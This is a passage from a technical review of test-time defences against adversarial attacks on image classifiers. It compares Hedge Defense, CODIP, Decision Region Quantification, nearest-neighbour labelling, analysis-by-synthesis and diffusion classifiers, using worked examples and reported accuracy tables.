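In the last row, a photograph counts as safe only if the network labels it correctly after each of the nine attacks. By that standard, Hedge Defense gains 2.5 points, compared with 6.5 against AutoAttack alone. AutoAttack combines four attacks but produces one altered image per photograph. If the defence corrects the network's label for that image, the photograph counts as safe against AutoAttack, even if another attack's image would still have fooled the network. Across all the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the paper, this worst-case gain ranges from 0.9 to 5.4 points.

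The defence also changes which attack is strongest. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduces accuracy to 54.47% and PGD reduces it to 55.83%. Hedge Defense raises accuracy to 69.98% against Carlini and Wagner's attack but only to 58.99% against PGD, so the attack that was slightly stronger without the defence is much easier to undo.

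The strongest network is almost certainly the WideResNet-70-16 that Blau and colleagues used for CODIP, as is its CIFAR-100 counterpart. That allows a rough comparison of the two defences:

| Data set and method | Clean images | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CODIP | 91.09 → 88.18% | 65.88 → 72.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Hedge Defense | 91.10 → 90.62% | 66.16 → 72.66% |
| CIFAR-100, CODIP | 69.15 → 59.83% | 36.90 → 44.66% |
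| CIFAR-100, Hedge Defense | 69.15 → 68.67% | 37.29 → 45.00% |

Hedge Defense improves accuracy under attack about as much as CODIP does, while losing only a small fraction as much clean accuracy and using 20 gradient computations per image instead of 300 or more. It does this without measuring the distance to any class, so CODIP's gain under this attack is weak evidence that the shortest distance identifies the true class. Both methods may be correcting the same images, those that AutoAttack pushed only just past the boundary. Comparing which images each method corrects would test this. CODIP's gains might also shrink, as Hedge Defense's do, if a photograph counted as an error whenever any of several attacked versions was misclassified.

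All these attacks targeted the undefended network. Wu and colleagues also used an approximate gradient to attack the network and the defence together. On another adversarially trained network, this attack lowered accuracy with Hedge Defense from 66.38% to 65.78%, which was still above the undefended network's 63.17% under PGD. Independent researchers have since evaluated the defence with their own adaptive attacks.

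### The claim about steepness

Wu and colleagues explain their results by local Lipschitzness, which is how fast a class's loss can change as the image changes. Adversarial training flattens the true class's loss around each training image, and they argue that this flattening extends to attacked images. Near an attacked image of a cat, the loss for "dog" should then be steeper than the loss for "cat". An attack on all classes at once mostly raises the steeper loss, so the prediction shifts from "dog" towards "cat".

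They work this out in a model with one input value x, two classes, +1 and −1, and a true boundary at 0. The scores are

f₊(x) = k_t·x for x > 0 and k_f·x for x < 0,

f₋(x) = −k_f·x for x > 0 and −k_t·x for x < 0,

with k_f much larger than k_t. The true class's score therefore always changes slowly and the wrong class's score quickly. The learned classifier has a small error that lowers f₊ by ζ(k_t + k_f), which moves its boundary from 0 to ζ. All clean inputs are more than ε from 0, and ζ is smaller than ε, so the classifier labels every clean input correctly.

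An attack of size ε shifts a clean input from between ε and ε + ζ to between 0 and ζ, where the classifier gives the wrong label. The defence then moves the input to lower the sum of the two scores. For positive x, that sum has slope k_t − k_f, which is negative, so the defence moves the input up by ε, back to where it started. Wu and colleagues point out that if k_t were larger than k_f, the defence would move the input the wrong way.

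In the model, the repair works because the slopes switch at the true boundary, while the labels switch at the learned one. This amounts to assuming that the slopes still identify the true class where the label is wrong.

The model also leaves out the softmax. Cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two scores, which here is (k_t + k_f)(x − ζ). This difference is linear in x and doesn't reflect the switch at 0. The summed cross-entropy is lowest at ζ, so raising it would push the attacked input further into the wrong region. The model therefore explains a defence that attacks raw scores, but the experiments used a different defence.

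The paper's direct test of the steepness claim uses the TRADES network. The wrong class's loss was generally steeper on attacked images that Hedge Defense corrected, and the true class's loss was generally steeper on images where it changed a correct label to a wrong one. Wu and colleagues don't say how they approximated the steepness. If they compared the losses before and after the defensive change, much of this result follows from selecting images whose label flipped. Suppose the true class is "cat", and the confidences go from 60% "dog" and 40% "cat" to 10% and 90%. The loss for "dog" rises by 1.79, and the loss for "cat" falls by 0.81. With two classes, the wrong class's loss changes more whenever the network ends up more confident in the true class than it was in the wrong one.

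With two classes, steepness at the attacked image itself gives the opposite answer. By the formula used for CODIP, the slope of a class's loss is then proportional to one minus the network's confidence in that class. The loss is therefore flatter for the class the network prefers, which on a mislabelled image is the wrong class. Additional classes can reverse this, but the claim can't hold at every mislabelled image on every network.

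Another experiment in the paper tests more directly how easily an attack can change a wrong label. PGD caused the TRADES network to mislabel 2,908 of the 8,492 CIFAR-10 images that it had labelled correctly. Wu and colleagues then attacked the label the network gave each altered image. This second attack changed 2,889 of the 2,908 wrong labels, 1,928 of them back to the true class. It changed only 2,551 of the 5,584 labels that were still correct after PGD.

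Wrong labels were thus much easier to change. However, PGD had already separated the images partly by margin, because those it failed to fool tend to have the widest margins. About a third of the fooled images didn't return to their true class when the second attack pushed them away from the wrong label. A defender also can't tell which labels are wrong and would have to attack all of them, which would have reduced the number of correct labels from 5,584 to 4,961.

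### Steep losses and short distances

If the loss for "dog" is steep, a small change to the input can greatly lower or raise the network's confidence in "dog". If the losses were linear, the distance to a given confidence would be the required drop in loss divided by the slope. When the network labels a cat "dog", the loss for "dog" is already lower than the loss for "cat". If it is also steeper, reaching the same confidence takes a shorter distance for "dog" than for "cat", so the distance rule returns "dog".

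Both claims can hold only if the loss bends, so that the "dog" loss rises quickly on the way back to "cat" but falls slowly on the way further into "dog". The gentle classifier has this shape, and its steep counterpart does not. This is what happens in each when an attacked input at 1.1 moves back by 1:

| Classifier | Change in wrong class's loss | Change in true class's loss | Distance to confidence in true class | Distance to confidence in wrong class | The distance rule returns |
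|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 2.10 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 3.90 | true class |
| steep | 2.45 | 1.25 | 0.77 | 0.10 | wrong class |

By this measure, the wrong class has the steeper loss in both versions, but the distance rule succeeds only in the gentle version. The steepness describes the route back to the true class, while the rule also depends on what lies in the other direction. Evidence for Wu and colleagues' claim is therefore compatible with the shortest-distance assumption but doesn't support it. Testing the assumption would require measuring how far each attacked image must move to reach the same confidence in each class.

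### Attacked images that resist noise

CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, labels a picture by comparing its embedding, a list of internal features, with the embeddings of the class names. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise to clean and PGD-attacked images and measured how far each embedding moved relative to its length. The attacked images' embeddings moved less than the clean images' under small noise, and moved disproportionately more only under stronger noise. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability".

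Xing and colleagues present their stability result as a contrast with Wu and colleagues' finding that attacked images are more vulnerable to small noise than clean ones. The two sets of results mostly agree once we account for which attack was used. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the images that noise repaired came mainly from attacks that stop near the boundary. Noise did almost nothing to PGD images, which are the ones Xing and colleagues used to measure stability.

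Their own defence, a test-time counterattack, moves the image so that its embedding goes as far as possible from where it was. It needs no class labels, and it mostly leaves alone images whose embedding moves normally under noise. Average accuracies over 16 data sets were:

| Method | Clean images | PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 | PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| random noise, 4/255 | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
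| Hedge Defense | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| counterattack | 59.75% (55.99% at the settings for 4/255) | 39.17% | 20.63% |

A perturbation within 4/255 can therefore move many of these images out of the wrong region, although random noise of the same size rarely does. Stability under noise is thus a poor guide to the distance in the best direction. The counterattack also gains much less on CLIP networks with supervised adversarial training, about 2 to 3 points at the smaller budget, whereas CODIP and Hedge Defense depend on such training.

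*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) repeated the measurement with much stronger noise. Averaged over eight data sets, the order reversed, and attacked embeddings moved considerably further than clean ones. After PGD attacks of 4/255, adding uniform noise of 48/255, twelve times the attack budget, raised accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%, but the same noise lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65.5%. Wu and colleagues' noise only equalled the attack budget, so their 0% for PGD doesn't rule out a similar recovery under stronger noise. But noise twelve times their budget would shift some pixel values by more than a third of the brightness range, which might make a 32-by-32 image too noisy to classify.

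Malik and colleagues interpret their results as showing that attacked images sit in small basins away from the features of natural images, where weak noise leaves an image in its basin but strong noise pushes it out. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the embeddings of clean and attacked images showed no meaningful difference in movement, which fits this interpretation. But the study measured how embeddings move under random noise, so it doesn't show how deep a basin is in pixels or how confident the network is inside it.

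An image deep in such a basin is a bad case for the shortest-distance rule, because it is likely to be in or near the wrong class's confident set, while the true class may be most of an attack budget away. Using small-scale stability as a clue to the right label would make matters worse, because at that scale the attacked image appears more stable than the clean one. The attacks in both CLIP papers targeted the network without its defence, and an adversary who prepared for the noise or the counterattack could look for a basin that is harder to leave.

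## Decision Region Quantification: choosing the most stable nearby region

The shortest-distance rule depends on a single point per class, so one narrow but confident "dog" region next to an attacked cat image is enough to mislead it. In *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*, Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues (2022) instead propose DRQ, which finds a confident point for each class near the input, attacks that point, and chooses the class whose confidence best withstands the attack. DRQ assumes that a network's confidence is more stable around images like its training data than around attacked images.

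### Three searches

Let f_i(z) be the network's confidence in class i at the point z. DRQ labels an input x in three steps:

1. Calibration sets a search radius R, the distance from x to the nearest point that the network assigns to a different class with confidence of at least τ.
2. Exploration finds, for each class i, the point z_i within R of x where the network labels the image i with the highest confidence. If there is no such point, DRQ drops the class.
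3. Quantification finds the lowest value of f_i within αR of z_i, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. This value is the class's score, and DRQ returns the class with the highest score.

Calibration uses FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change, so it measures almost the same distance to a confident set that the distance rule uses to classify. DRQ, however, uses this distance only to decide how far to search. The other two steps use PGD, first to raise the confidence in class i and then to lower it.

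For adversarially trained networks, Schwinn and colleagues skip calibration and set R to twice the training budget. On CIFAR-10, this makes R 16/255 in ℓ∞ or 1.0 in ℓ2. They set α to 0.5, so the second radius equals the training budget. This pairing is sensible because, if the attack stayed within the training budget, the clean image is inside the first search area, and adversarial training is meant to keep the true class's confidence high everywhere within the second radius of that image.

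The paper illustrates the steps with a support vector machine trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. One point lies in a small region of class 2 surrounded by a larger region of class 1. Calibration draws a circle around this point that just reaches a confident point of class 1. Exploration then finds the most confident point of each class inside the circle. An attack soon lowers the confidence of the class 2 point because the region around it is small, while the class 1 point keeps more of its confidence. DRQ therefore changes the original point's label from 2 to 1. When it relabels every point in the plane, the small region disappears.

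That is a correction only if the small region is a mistake. The point's true label is unclear from the caption, which describes it as a misclassified point "from class 2".

### Why the second radius is half the first

At α = 0 there is no second attack, and DRQ chooses the class that can reach the highest confidence within R. This is close to what Hedge Defense does with two classes. At α = 1 the second search always includes the input, because z_i is at most R away from it. No class can then score higher than its confidence at the input, which is a point the adversary chose. At α = 0.5, if z_i is on the edge of the first search area, the second search reaches only halfway back to the input.

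Schwinn and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the middle value. Take two classes and let u be the confidence in the true one. Suppose the input is at the bottom of a dip in u, and u curves upward around it at a rate of at least μ, out to a distance of 2R. They prove that DRQ raises the confidence in the true class by at least

min(α², (1 − α)²) · μR².

This is largest at α = 0.5, where it equals μR²/4.

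The guarantee is weak. Confidence cannot exceed one, and the assumed curvature makes u rise by at least 4μR² between the bottom of the dip and the edge of the area. So μR² is at most 1/4, and the guaranteed increase is at most 1/16. An increase that small can change the label only if the network's confidence in the wrong class was at most about 53%. The condition also describes a dip at least as wide as the whole area DRQ searches, but the small region in the paper's illustration is narrower. The better reason for using 0.5 is that it worked well in preliminary experiments.

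### A class that is near but unstable

A classifier with one input value is enough to separate nearness from stability. Let r be the distance from the input to the point 2, and let class A's logit lead over class B by

10r − 3 for r up to 0.5, and r + 1.5 beyond that.

Class A then covers everything except a pocket of B between 1.7 and 2.3. The clean input is 1, where the network is 92% confident in A. An adversary with a budget of 1 moves it to 1.75, where the network is 62% confident in B.

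With a required lead of 2, B's confident set is 0.15 away and A's is 0.25 away, so the distance rule returns B. DRQ with R set to 2, twice the budget, finds its best point for A at −0.25 and its best point for B at 2, in the middle of the pocket. An attack of size 1 from A's point lowers the confidence in A only to 94%, while an attack of the same size from B's point leaves the pocket and lowers the confidence in B to 8%, so DRQ returns A.

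| Method | Result for A | Result for B | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest distance | 0.25 | 0.15 | B |
| DRQ, R = 2 | 94% | 8% | A |
| DRQ, R calibrated at 95% confidence | 91% | 11% | A |
| DRQ, R calibrated at the input's own confidence | 50% | 73% | B |

The last row uses the setting that Schwinn and colleagues chose for networks without adversarial training, where τ is the network's confidence at the input. The nearest point with 62% confidence in A is only 0.1 away, so DRQ searches only within that distance, where the pocket seems stable. The calibrated radius shrinks as the pocket does, so DRQ can fail to expose it. When the researchers tried DRQ on networks trained with neither adversarial examples nor special data augmentation, it made no considerable difference to robustness or clean accuracy, and the calibrated radii were orders of magnitude smaller than on adversarially trained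 networks. They suggest that DRQ can improve robustness only in networks that already have some.

If 1.75 is instead an unaltered image of B, a class whose images occupy a narrow range, then the distance rule is right and DRQ with R = 2 is wrong. Choosing by stability favours classes with broad regions, whether or not they are correct.

The triangle inequality gives a condition for DRQ like the 2ε condition for the distance rule. It applies to a slightly idealised method, in which exploration finds each class's most stable point instead of its most confident one. An attack of size ε moves the centre of the search by at most ε, so a search of radius R always covers every point within R − ε of the clean image and none beyond R + ε. DRQ classifies the image correctly under every such attack if the true class has a point within R − ε that is more stable than any wrong class's point within R +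 ε. With R = 2ε, these distances are ε and 3ε.

A narrow, confident region of a wrong class right beside the clean image violates the distance rule's condition, but Decision Region Quantification's condition still holds. That condition can fail when a broad region of a wrong class begins 2.5ε away, even if the distance rule's condition is met.

### Why DRQ does not measure stability at the input

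Schwinn and colleagues warn that it is essential to run exploration even for the class the network already predicts, although the input is itself a point of that class. When they measured the predicted class's stability directly at the input, an adversary could mislead DRQ by changing the input's distance to another class's boundary.

A linear score shows how serious this is. Let A's lead be 3(1 − x), so that the boundary is at x = 1, with R = 2 and α = 0.5. At x = 0.9 the network returns A. If DRQ skips exploration for A, it attacks the input directly, which pushes it across the boundary and leaves confidence in A at only 6%. For B, DRQ first moves to x = 2.9, well inside B's region, and an attack from there leaves confidence in B at 94%, so DRQ returns B. This version reverses the network's label for every input within 1 of the boundary. An adversary starting from x = −0.5 needs a change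 of just over 0.5 to fool it, compared with 1.5 to fool the network.

When DRQ explores for both classes, A's best point is −1.1 and its score is 96%, so DRQ returns A. On this classifier, the full method always returns the same class as the network, as the distance rule does on two-class linear models.

Exploration gives every class the same chance to move to a more stable region nearby before the classes are compared. The adversary still has some control, because they choose the input on which the search is centred. Stable regions of a wrong class can exist, and the adversary can look for an input from which the search reaches one. The distance rule has no exploration step, so it measures every distance from the point the adversary chose.

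### Attacks that look for stable mistakes

Schwinn and colleagues tested DRQ with four standard attacks from the AutoAttack collection and two adaptive attacks of their own. Both adaptive attacks search for a mislabelled image that stays mislabelled when it is altered further. At each of 100 steps, the first averages the gradients from 10 copies of the image with random noise added. The second averages over 4 copies, each altered by a 7-step attack. Neither stops at the first wrong label, so both tend to produce confident mistakes.

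On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training for ℓ∞, accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Attack | Undefended | DRQ, ℓ∞ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 44.35 | 71.43 | 27.08 |
| Square | 51.22 | 72.28 | 21.06 |
| APGD on the logit differences | 47.05 | 62.27 | 15.22 |
| APGD on the cross-entropy | 45.83 | 58.97 | 13.14 |
| adaptive, random noise | 46.77 | 52.62 | 5.85 |
| adaptive, short attacks | 53.59 | 53.73 | 0.14 |
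| worst case over all attacks | 43.37 | 48.52 | 5.15 |

DRQ helps less the more an attack optimizes for stability, and it gives almost no gain against the second adaptive attack. But that attack is also the least effective of these six on the undefended network, because stable mistakes are harder to find than ordinary ones. DRQ helps by forcing the adversary to find a stable mistake.

Counting an image as an error if any attack succeeds, the results on all five networks were:

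| Data set and training | Undefended | DRQ, ℓ∞ | DRQ, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (the network above) | 43.37% | 48.52% | 43.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (a stronger network) | 61.51% | 64.41% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 66.77% | 75.16% | 72.65% |
| CIFAR-10, no adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 19.01% | 24.19% | 17.79% |

The paper's text states an improvement of up to 5.15 points, though its results include a gain of 8.39 points on the ℓ2-trained network. The improvement also depends on the norm, as the ℓ2 version adds almost nothing on the first network and lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100.

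On the network without adversarial training, DRQ correctly labels 84.49% of images after FAB, which moves them just past the decision boundary, but none after the adaptive attacks. If the paper had tested only FAB, 84.49% would have been its best result.

In a second experiment relevant to the idealised condition above, the researchers replaced the PGD attack in the exploration step with their noise-averaging attack, which favours stable points over merely confident ones. Worst-case accuracy on the first network rose from 48.52% to 49.56%, and clean accuracy from 82.44% to 83.01%. Stability at the point where exploration ends seems to matter, though the improvement is small.

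Replacing either search with random noise removed the benefit altogether. Accuracy under attack then fell between 0.27 and 0.75 points below the undefended network's, against a gain of 5.85 for the full method. (That figure matches the gain against the first adaptive attack, not the worst-case gain of 5.15.)

Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether DRQ merely makes gradients useless to the attacker, a common reason defences appear to work. Accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 32/255, as it should in a sound evaluation. Quadrupling the number of attack steps lowered it only from 48.52% to 47.93%. They then attacked the complete method by computing gradients through all of DRQ's searches. With equal numbers of steps, this attack succeeded on just 0.11 percentage points more images than the adaptive attacks and took much more computation. The gradients tended to vanish or explode over so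 many steps, so this last result is little evidence of how a better-designed attack would do. In their conference slides, the researchers leave open whether DRQ can "stand the test of time".

### Rotated and corrupted images

DRQ does better on inputs that were not chosen to defeat it. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 20 degrees, it raised the first network's accuracy from 43.74% to 61.31%. The ℓ2 version raised the accuracy of the network without adversarial training, whose accuracy was 0% under the worst attacks, from 74.93% to 87.66%. Gains on noise, blur and other corruptions were much smaller, at most about two points.

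A rotation usually changes the pixels by far more than R, so these corrections almost certainly don't come from finding the upright image again, since it would lie outside the search area. They suggest that the true class often has a stable region near an image that has changed for some harmless reason. This supports the stability assumption for ordinary disturbances, but the 0% in the same paper shows that the assumption fails on a network without adversarial training once someone looks for exceptions.

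For images that DRQ corrected after an attack, the researchers compared the direction of the attack with the direction from the attacked image to DRQ's most stable point. The average cosine similarity between the two was slightly negative, so they were weakly opposed. The researchers conclude that DRQ removes the adversary's change, but many of the similarities were close to zero, which means most of the movement was sideways rather than back toward the clean image.

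### DRQ and CODIP on the same networks

Blau and colleagues ran DRQ and CODIP, their distance-based method, on the same networks and the same AutoAttack images. Each cell gives DRQ's accuracy and then CODIP's, in percent:

| Data set, network and training | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 88.79 / 87.40 | 45.37 / 51.66 | 7.09 / 14.96 | 77.56 / 78.66 | 51.28 / 59.82 |
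| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ2 | 90.99 / 88.23 | 58.66 / 59.99 | 13.69 / 11.45 | 84.12 / 85.56 | 64.69 / 66.15 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | 87.17 / 85.00 | 66.23 / 66.86 | 33.62 / 34.88 | 72.24 / 74.24 | 44.56 / 53.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ | 90.77 / 88.18 | 71.00 / 72.02 | 35.89 / 40.30 | 72.87 / 75.90 | 39.51 / 49.21 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | 61.32 / 55.18 | 38.22 / 37.61 | 19.41 / 19.72 | 44.58 / 45.86 | 26.78 / 32.79 |
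| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ | 69.12 / 59.83 | 43.96 / 44.66 | 20.25 / 23.81 | 48.95 / 51.32 | 25.43 / 37.02 |

CODIP is more accurate in 22 of the 24 comparisons under attack, while DRQ is more accurate on clean images every time. On the larger CIFAR-100 network, DRQ loses 0.03 points of clean accuracy and CODIP loses 9.32. These results give little support to the worry that DRQ would relabel unaltered images of classes with narrow regions. Either such images are rare, or the search radius is too small for the narrowness to matter.

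At ℓ∞ 8/255 the methods are mostly within about a point and a half of each other. CODIP's lead is largest at ℓ2 1.0, where it exceeds eight points on four of the six networks. Blau and colleagues point out that DRQ searches only a neighbourhood of the input, while CODIP has no fixed limit, which may explain the larger lead. If they used the radii that Schwinn and colleagues recommend, an ℓ2 attack of 1.0 that concentrates its change on a few pixels could leave the clean image outside DRQ's ℓ∞ search area. Blau and colleagues also tuned two of CODIP's settings for each network. Because the methods differ in search range and tuning, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a class by nearness rather than stability.

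The running times need a similar correction, because most of the gap between DRQ and CODIP probably comes from their code rather than the methods. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, DRQ took 1,441 times as long as the base classifier and CODIP took 126 times as long. But Schwinn and colleagues found 20 steps enough for each of DRQ's two main searches, which makes 400 gradient computations for ten classes, compared with CODIP's 300. That difference is too small to explain an elevenfold gap in running time. DRQ's time grows about tenfold from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, as it would if its code handled one class at a time. CODIP takes the same time for five classes as for ten on the ResNet-50, which suggests that its code runs them in parallel.

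Schwinn and colleagues rule out using a top-k filter like CODIP's when DRQ is under attack, because an adversary could exploit the filter. They therefore left ImageNet out of their attack tests.

All the attacks in this comparison targeted the base classifier. The earlier version of the CODIP paper cites DRQ as a precedent for testing this way, but Schwinn and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacks. On their first network, DRQ gained 13 points against the strongest standard attack, but only 5 when the adaptive attacks were included. That drop is several times CODIP's typical lead at 8/255, so attacks designed for each method could reverse the methods' ranking.

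Attacks that aim only to fool the base classifier can show that the true class is often still recoverable by nearness or by stability. They can't show that it is hard to make a wrong class the nearest or the most stable, because no attack tried to do either. Images that both methods correct also give no reason to prefer one assumption over the other. To compare the assumptions, researchers could record both methods' answers for each attacked image, using the same norm and range for both searches, and count how often each is right when the nearest class is not the most stable one.

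## Measuring distance to a class's images instead of a classifier's regions

CODIP, Hedge Defense and DRQ all rely on the network that the adversary attacked, so the network's mistakes can lead to wrong answers. A defender could instead measure the distance to actual pictures of dogs and cats, which stay the same even if the network's boundary is in the wrong place.

### How far apart the classes are

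A data set is r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in ℓ∞ distance on four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

| Data set | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Usual attack budget |
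|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN training figure excludes three bad examples out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and very noisy images. Apart from these exceptions, every distance in the table is more than twice the usual budget.

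Nearest-neighbour labelling gives an input the label of the closest stored image. Suppose the closest two stored images with different labels are S apart. Each stored image is then at distance zero from its own class and at least S from every other class, so by the 2ε condition no change smaller than S/2 can alter its label. On CIFAR-10, this protects every training image against changes of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

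Yang and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider a classifier that has access to every image each class could produce and assigns each input to the class whose set of images is nearest. If the sets are r-separated, this classifier labels every image correctly, and no attack smaller than r can change those labels. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data, and that the trade-off seen in practice comes from current training methods.

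### Why a new image may be nearest to another class

A test photograph isn't among the stored images, so its distance to its own class is no longer zero. Let a be the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest stored image of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest stored image of any other class. By the 2ε condition, the nearest stored image will still have the correct label after any attack of size ε if b − a > 2ε. The separation figures give a lower limit on b but no limit on a.

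In the worst case on CIFAR-10, b is 0.220, so a guarantee at 8/255 would need a training image of the same class that matches the photograph to within 0.157 in each of its 3,072 values. Two photographs of different cats will almost never match that closely, because a different background is enough to exceed the limit.

Separation is also weak evidence that images with the same label look alike. If someone relabelled CIFAR-10 at random, images with different labels would still be at least as far apart as the two closest images in the collection. The table rules out near-copies with conflicting labels, but it doesn't show that cats resemble other cats more than they resemble dogs.

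In raw pixels, the stored image nearest to a photograph often belongs to the wrong class, even when the photograph hasn't been attacked. Nearest-neighbour labelling of CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance, a common exercise in introductory courses, gets fewer than 40% of test photographs right. Two pictures with a similar blue background can be close in pixels although one contains a bird and the other a ship.

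Handwritten digits are easier, because they are centred and have plain backgrounds. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier labels 96.9% of clean test digits correctly. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, its accuracy falls to 22%, even though half the separation between training digits of different classes is 0.37. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so shifting the edge of a stroke by one pixel can produce an ℓ∞ distance close to 1. Two 7s by different writers may therefore be almost as far apart in ℓ∞ as a 7 and a 1.

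Yang and colleagues state that their ideal classifier differs from nearest-neighbour labelling on any finite sample, and that their measurements don't prove perfect accuracy on new images. To get closer to the ideal, a defender has to fill in the images that each class could produce but nobody has collected, and a generative model is meant to do this.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each of the ten MNIST digits. Each one is a variational autoencoder, which learns to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The model for 7 learned only from 7s, so most codes produce some version of a 7. To label an input x, their method, called ABS for "analysis by synthesis", does the following for each digit c:

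1. Try 8,000 random latent codes and keep the one whose image fits x best.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Record how well the resulting image fits x, with a penalty for unusual codes.

Writing G_c(z) for the image that the model for digit c makes from code z, the recorded score is, up to a constant,

the largest value over z of −‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − ‖z‖²/2,

where σ sets how much weight a poor fit carries. The digit with the highest score wins. An autoencoder also has an encoder, a network that guesses the code directly from the image, but Schott and colleagues use it only in training because an adversary could fool it like any other network.

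Without the penalty on z, this is a shortest-distance rule. Let d_c be the ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest image that model c can make. The rule returns the true digit y against every attack smaller than (d_c − d_y)/2 for all wrong digits c, which is the 2ε condition again. Schott and colleagues' guarantee reduces to the same expression without the penalty. With the penalty, the guaranteed attack size averages 0.69 in ℓ2 over the test set. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best code, which is plausible here because the codes are short and the search starts from the best of thousands of guesses.

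A digit counted as misclassified if any attack in a large collection fooled the classifier within the budget. Binary ABS first rounds the input's pixels to black or white. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ0 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
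| nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS is by far the best in ℓ2, the norm in which it measures fit. Its 8% accuracy in ℓ∞ is not surprising, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by 8.4 in ℓ2, more than five times the ℓ2 limit in the table. Binary ABS does much better in ℓ∞, but rounding alone lifts an ordinary network from 0% to 64%, so most of that gain does not come from synthesis. Rounding also halves ABS's accuracy in ℓ2, presumably because an adversary can push a few grey pixels across the threshold and the rounding then enlarges the change.

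The smallest input changes that altered ABS's classification tended to produce digits that people also find ambiguous. This is the behaviour expected under the shortest-distance explanation, and it occurs in ABS because an input has to look more like a 9 to get closer to the images of a 9.

ABS's search over codes makes its gradients difficult to compute, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used attacks that need no gradients and an adaptive attack that moves the image in steps of 1% toward the best reconstruction from the most likely wrong digit. At an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, accuracy was 85% under the adaptive attack and 80% under all the attacks combined. Half the digit images withstood every attack at distances up to 2.3, more than three times the average guaranteed distance. Between the guaranteed distance and 2.3, the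 only evidence of robustness is that none of these attacks succeeded.

Modelling each class's images does not by itself make a classifier robust. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later attacked three other generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0% for two of them and 8.2% for the third. ABS is also hard to extend to photographs. A preliminary CIFAR-10 version classified 54% of clean test images correctly, and the computation required grows with every added class.

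### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, it receives images with various amounts of random noise added and learns to predict that noise. Many diffusion models also take a class label as a hint. A diffusion classifier runs such a model on an input with each label in turn and chooses the label under which it predicts the noise best. If n is the added noise and n̂(x_t, t, c) the model's prediction from the noisy image x_t at noise level t with label c, the error for class c is

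E(x, c) = the average of w_t‖n̂(x_t, t, c) − n‖² over noise samples and noise levels,

where w_t is the weight of each level. The softmax of the negative errors gives the class probabilities. This average approximates how unlikely the image is under the model of class c, up to a constant.

Chen and colleagues derived the error of an ideal model of a finite set of images. At each noise level, this error is a weight times the squared length of an average difference between the input and the class's images. The nearest image dominates the average when there is little noise, but as noise increases, the images come to count about equally and the error reflects the distance to the class's mean image.

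Suppose images are single numbers, class A has images at 0 and 10, class B has one at 3, and the input is 1. At low noise, the squared distance to the nearest image is 1 for A and 4 for B, so A fits better. At high noise, the squared distance to the class mean is 16 for A, whose mean is 5, and 4 for B, so B fits better. The ideal classifier gives the most weight to low noise levels, which makes it roughly a blurred nearest-neighbour rule.

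The ideal classifier scored 100% under attack on CIFAR-10, but Chen and colleagues had fitted it to the test images as well as the training images, so its collection already contained the clean original of every attacked image. That result was therefore close to certain in advance, by the argument from separation. An ideal model fitted only to the training images would be nearly a nearest-neighbour classifier and so would have poor accuracy. The trained model classifies 93.55% of clean test images correctly because it falls short of that optimum in a way that lets it generalise to images it has not seen.

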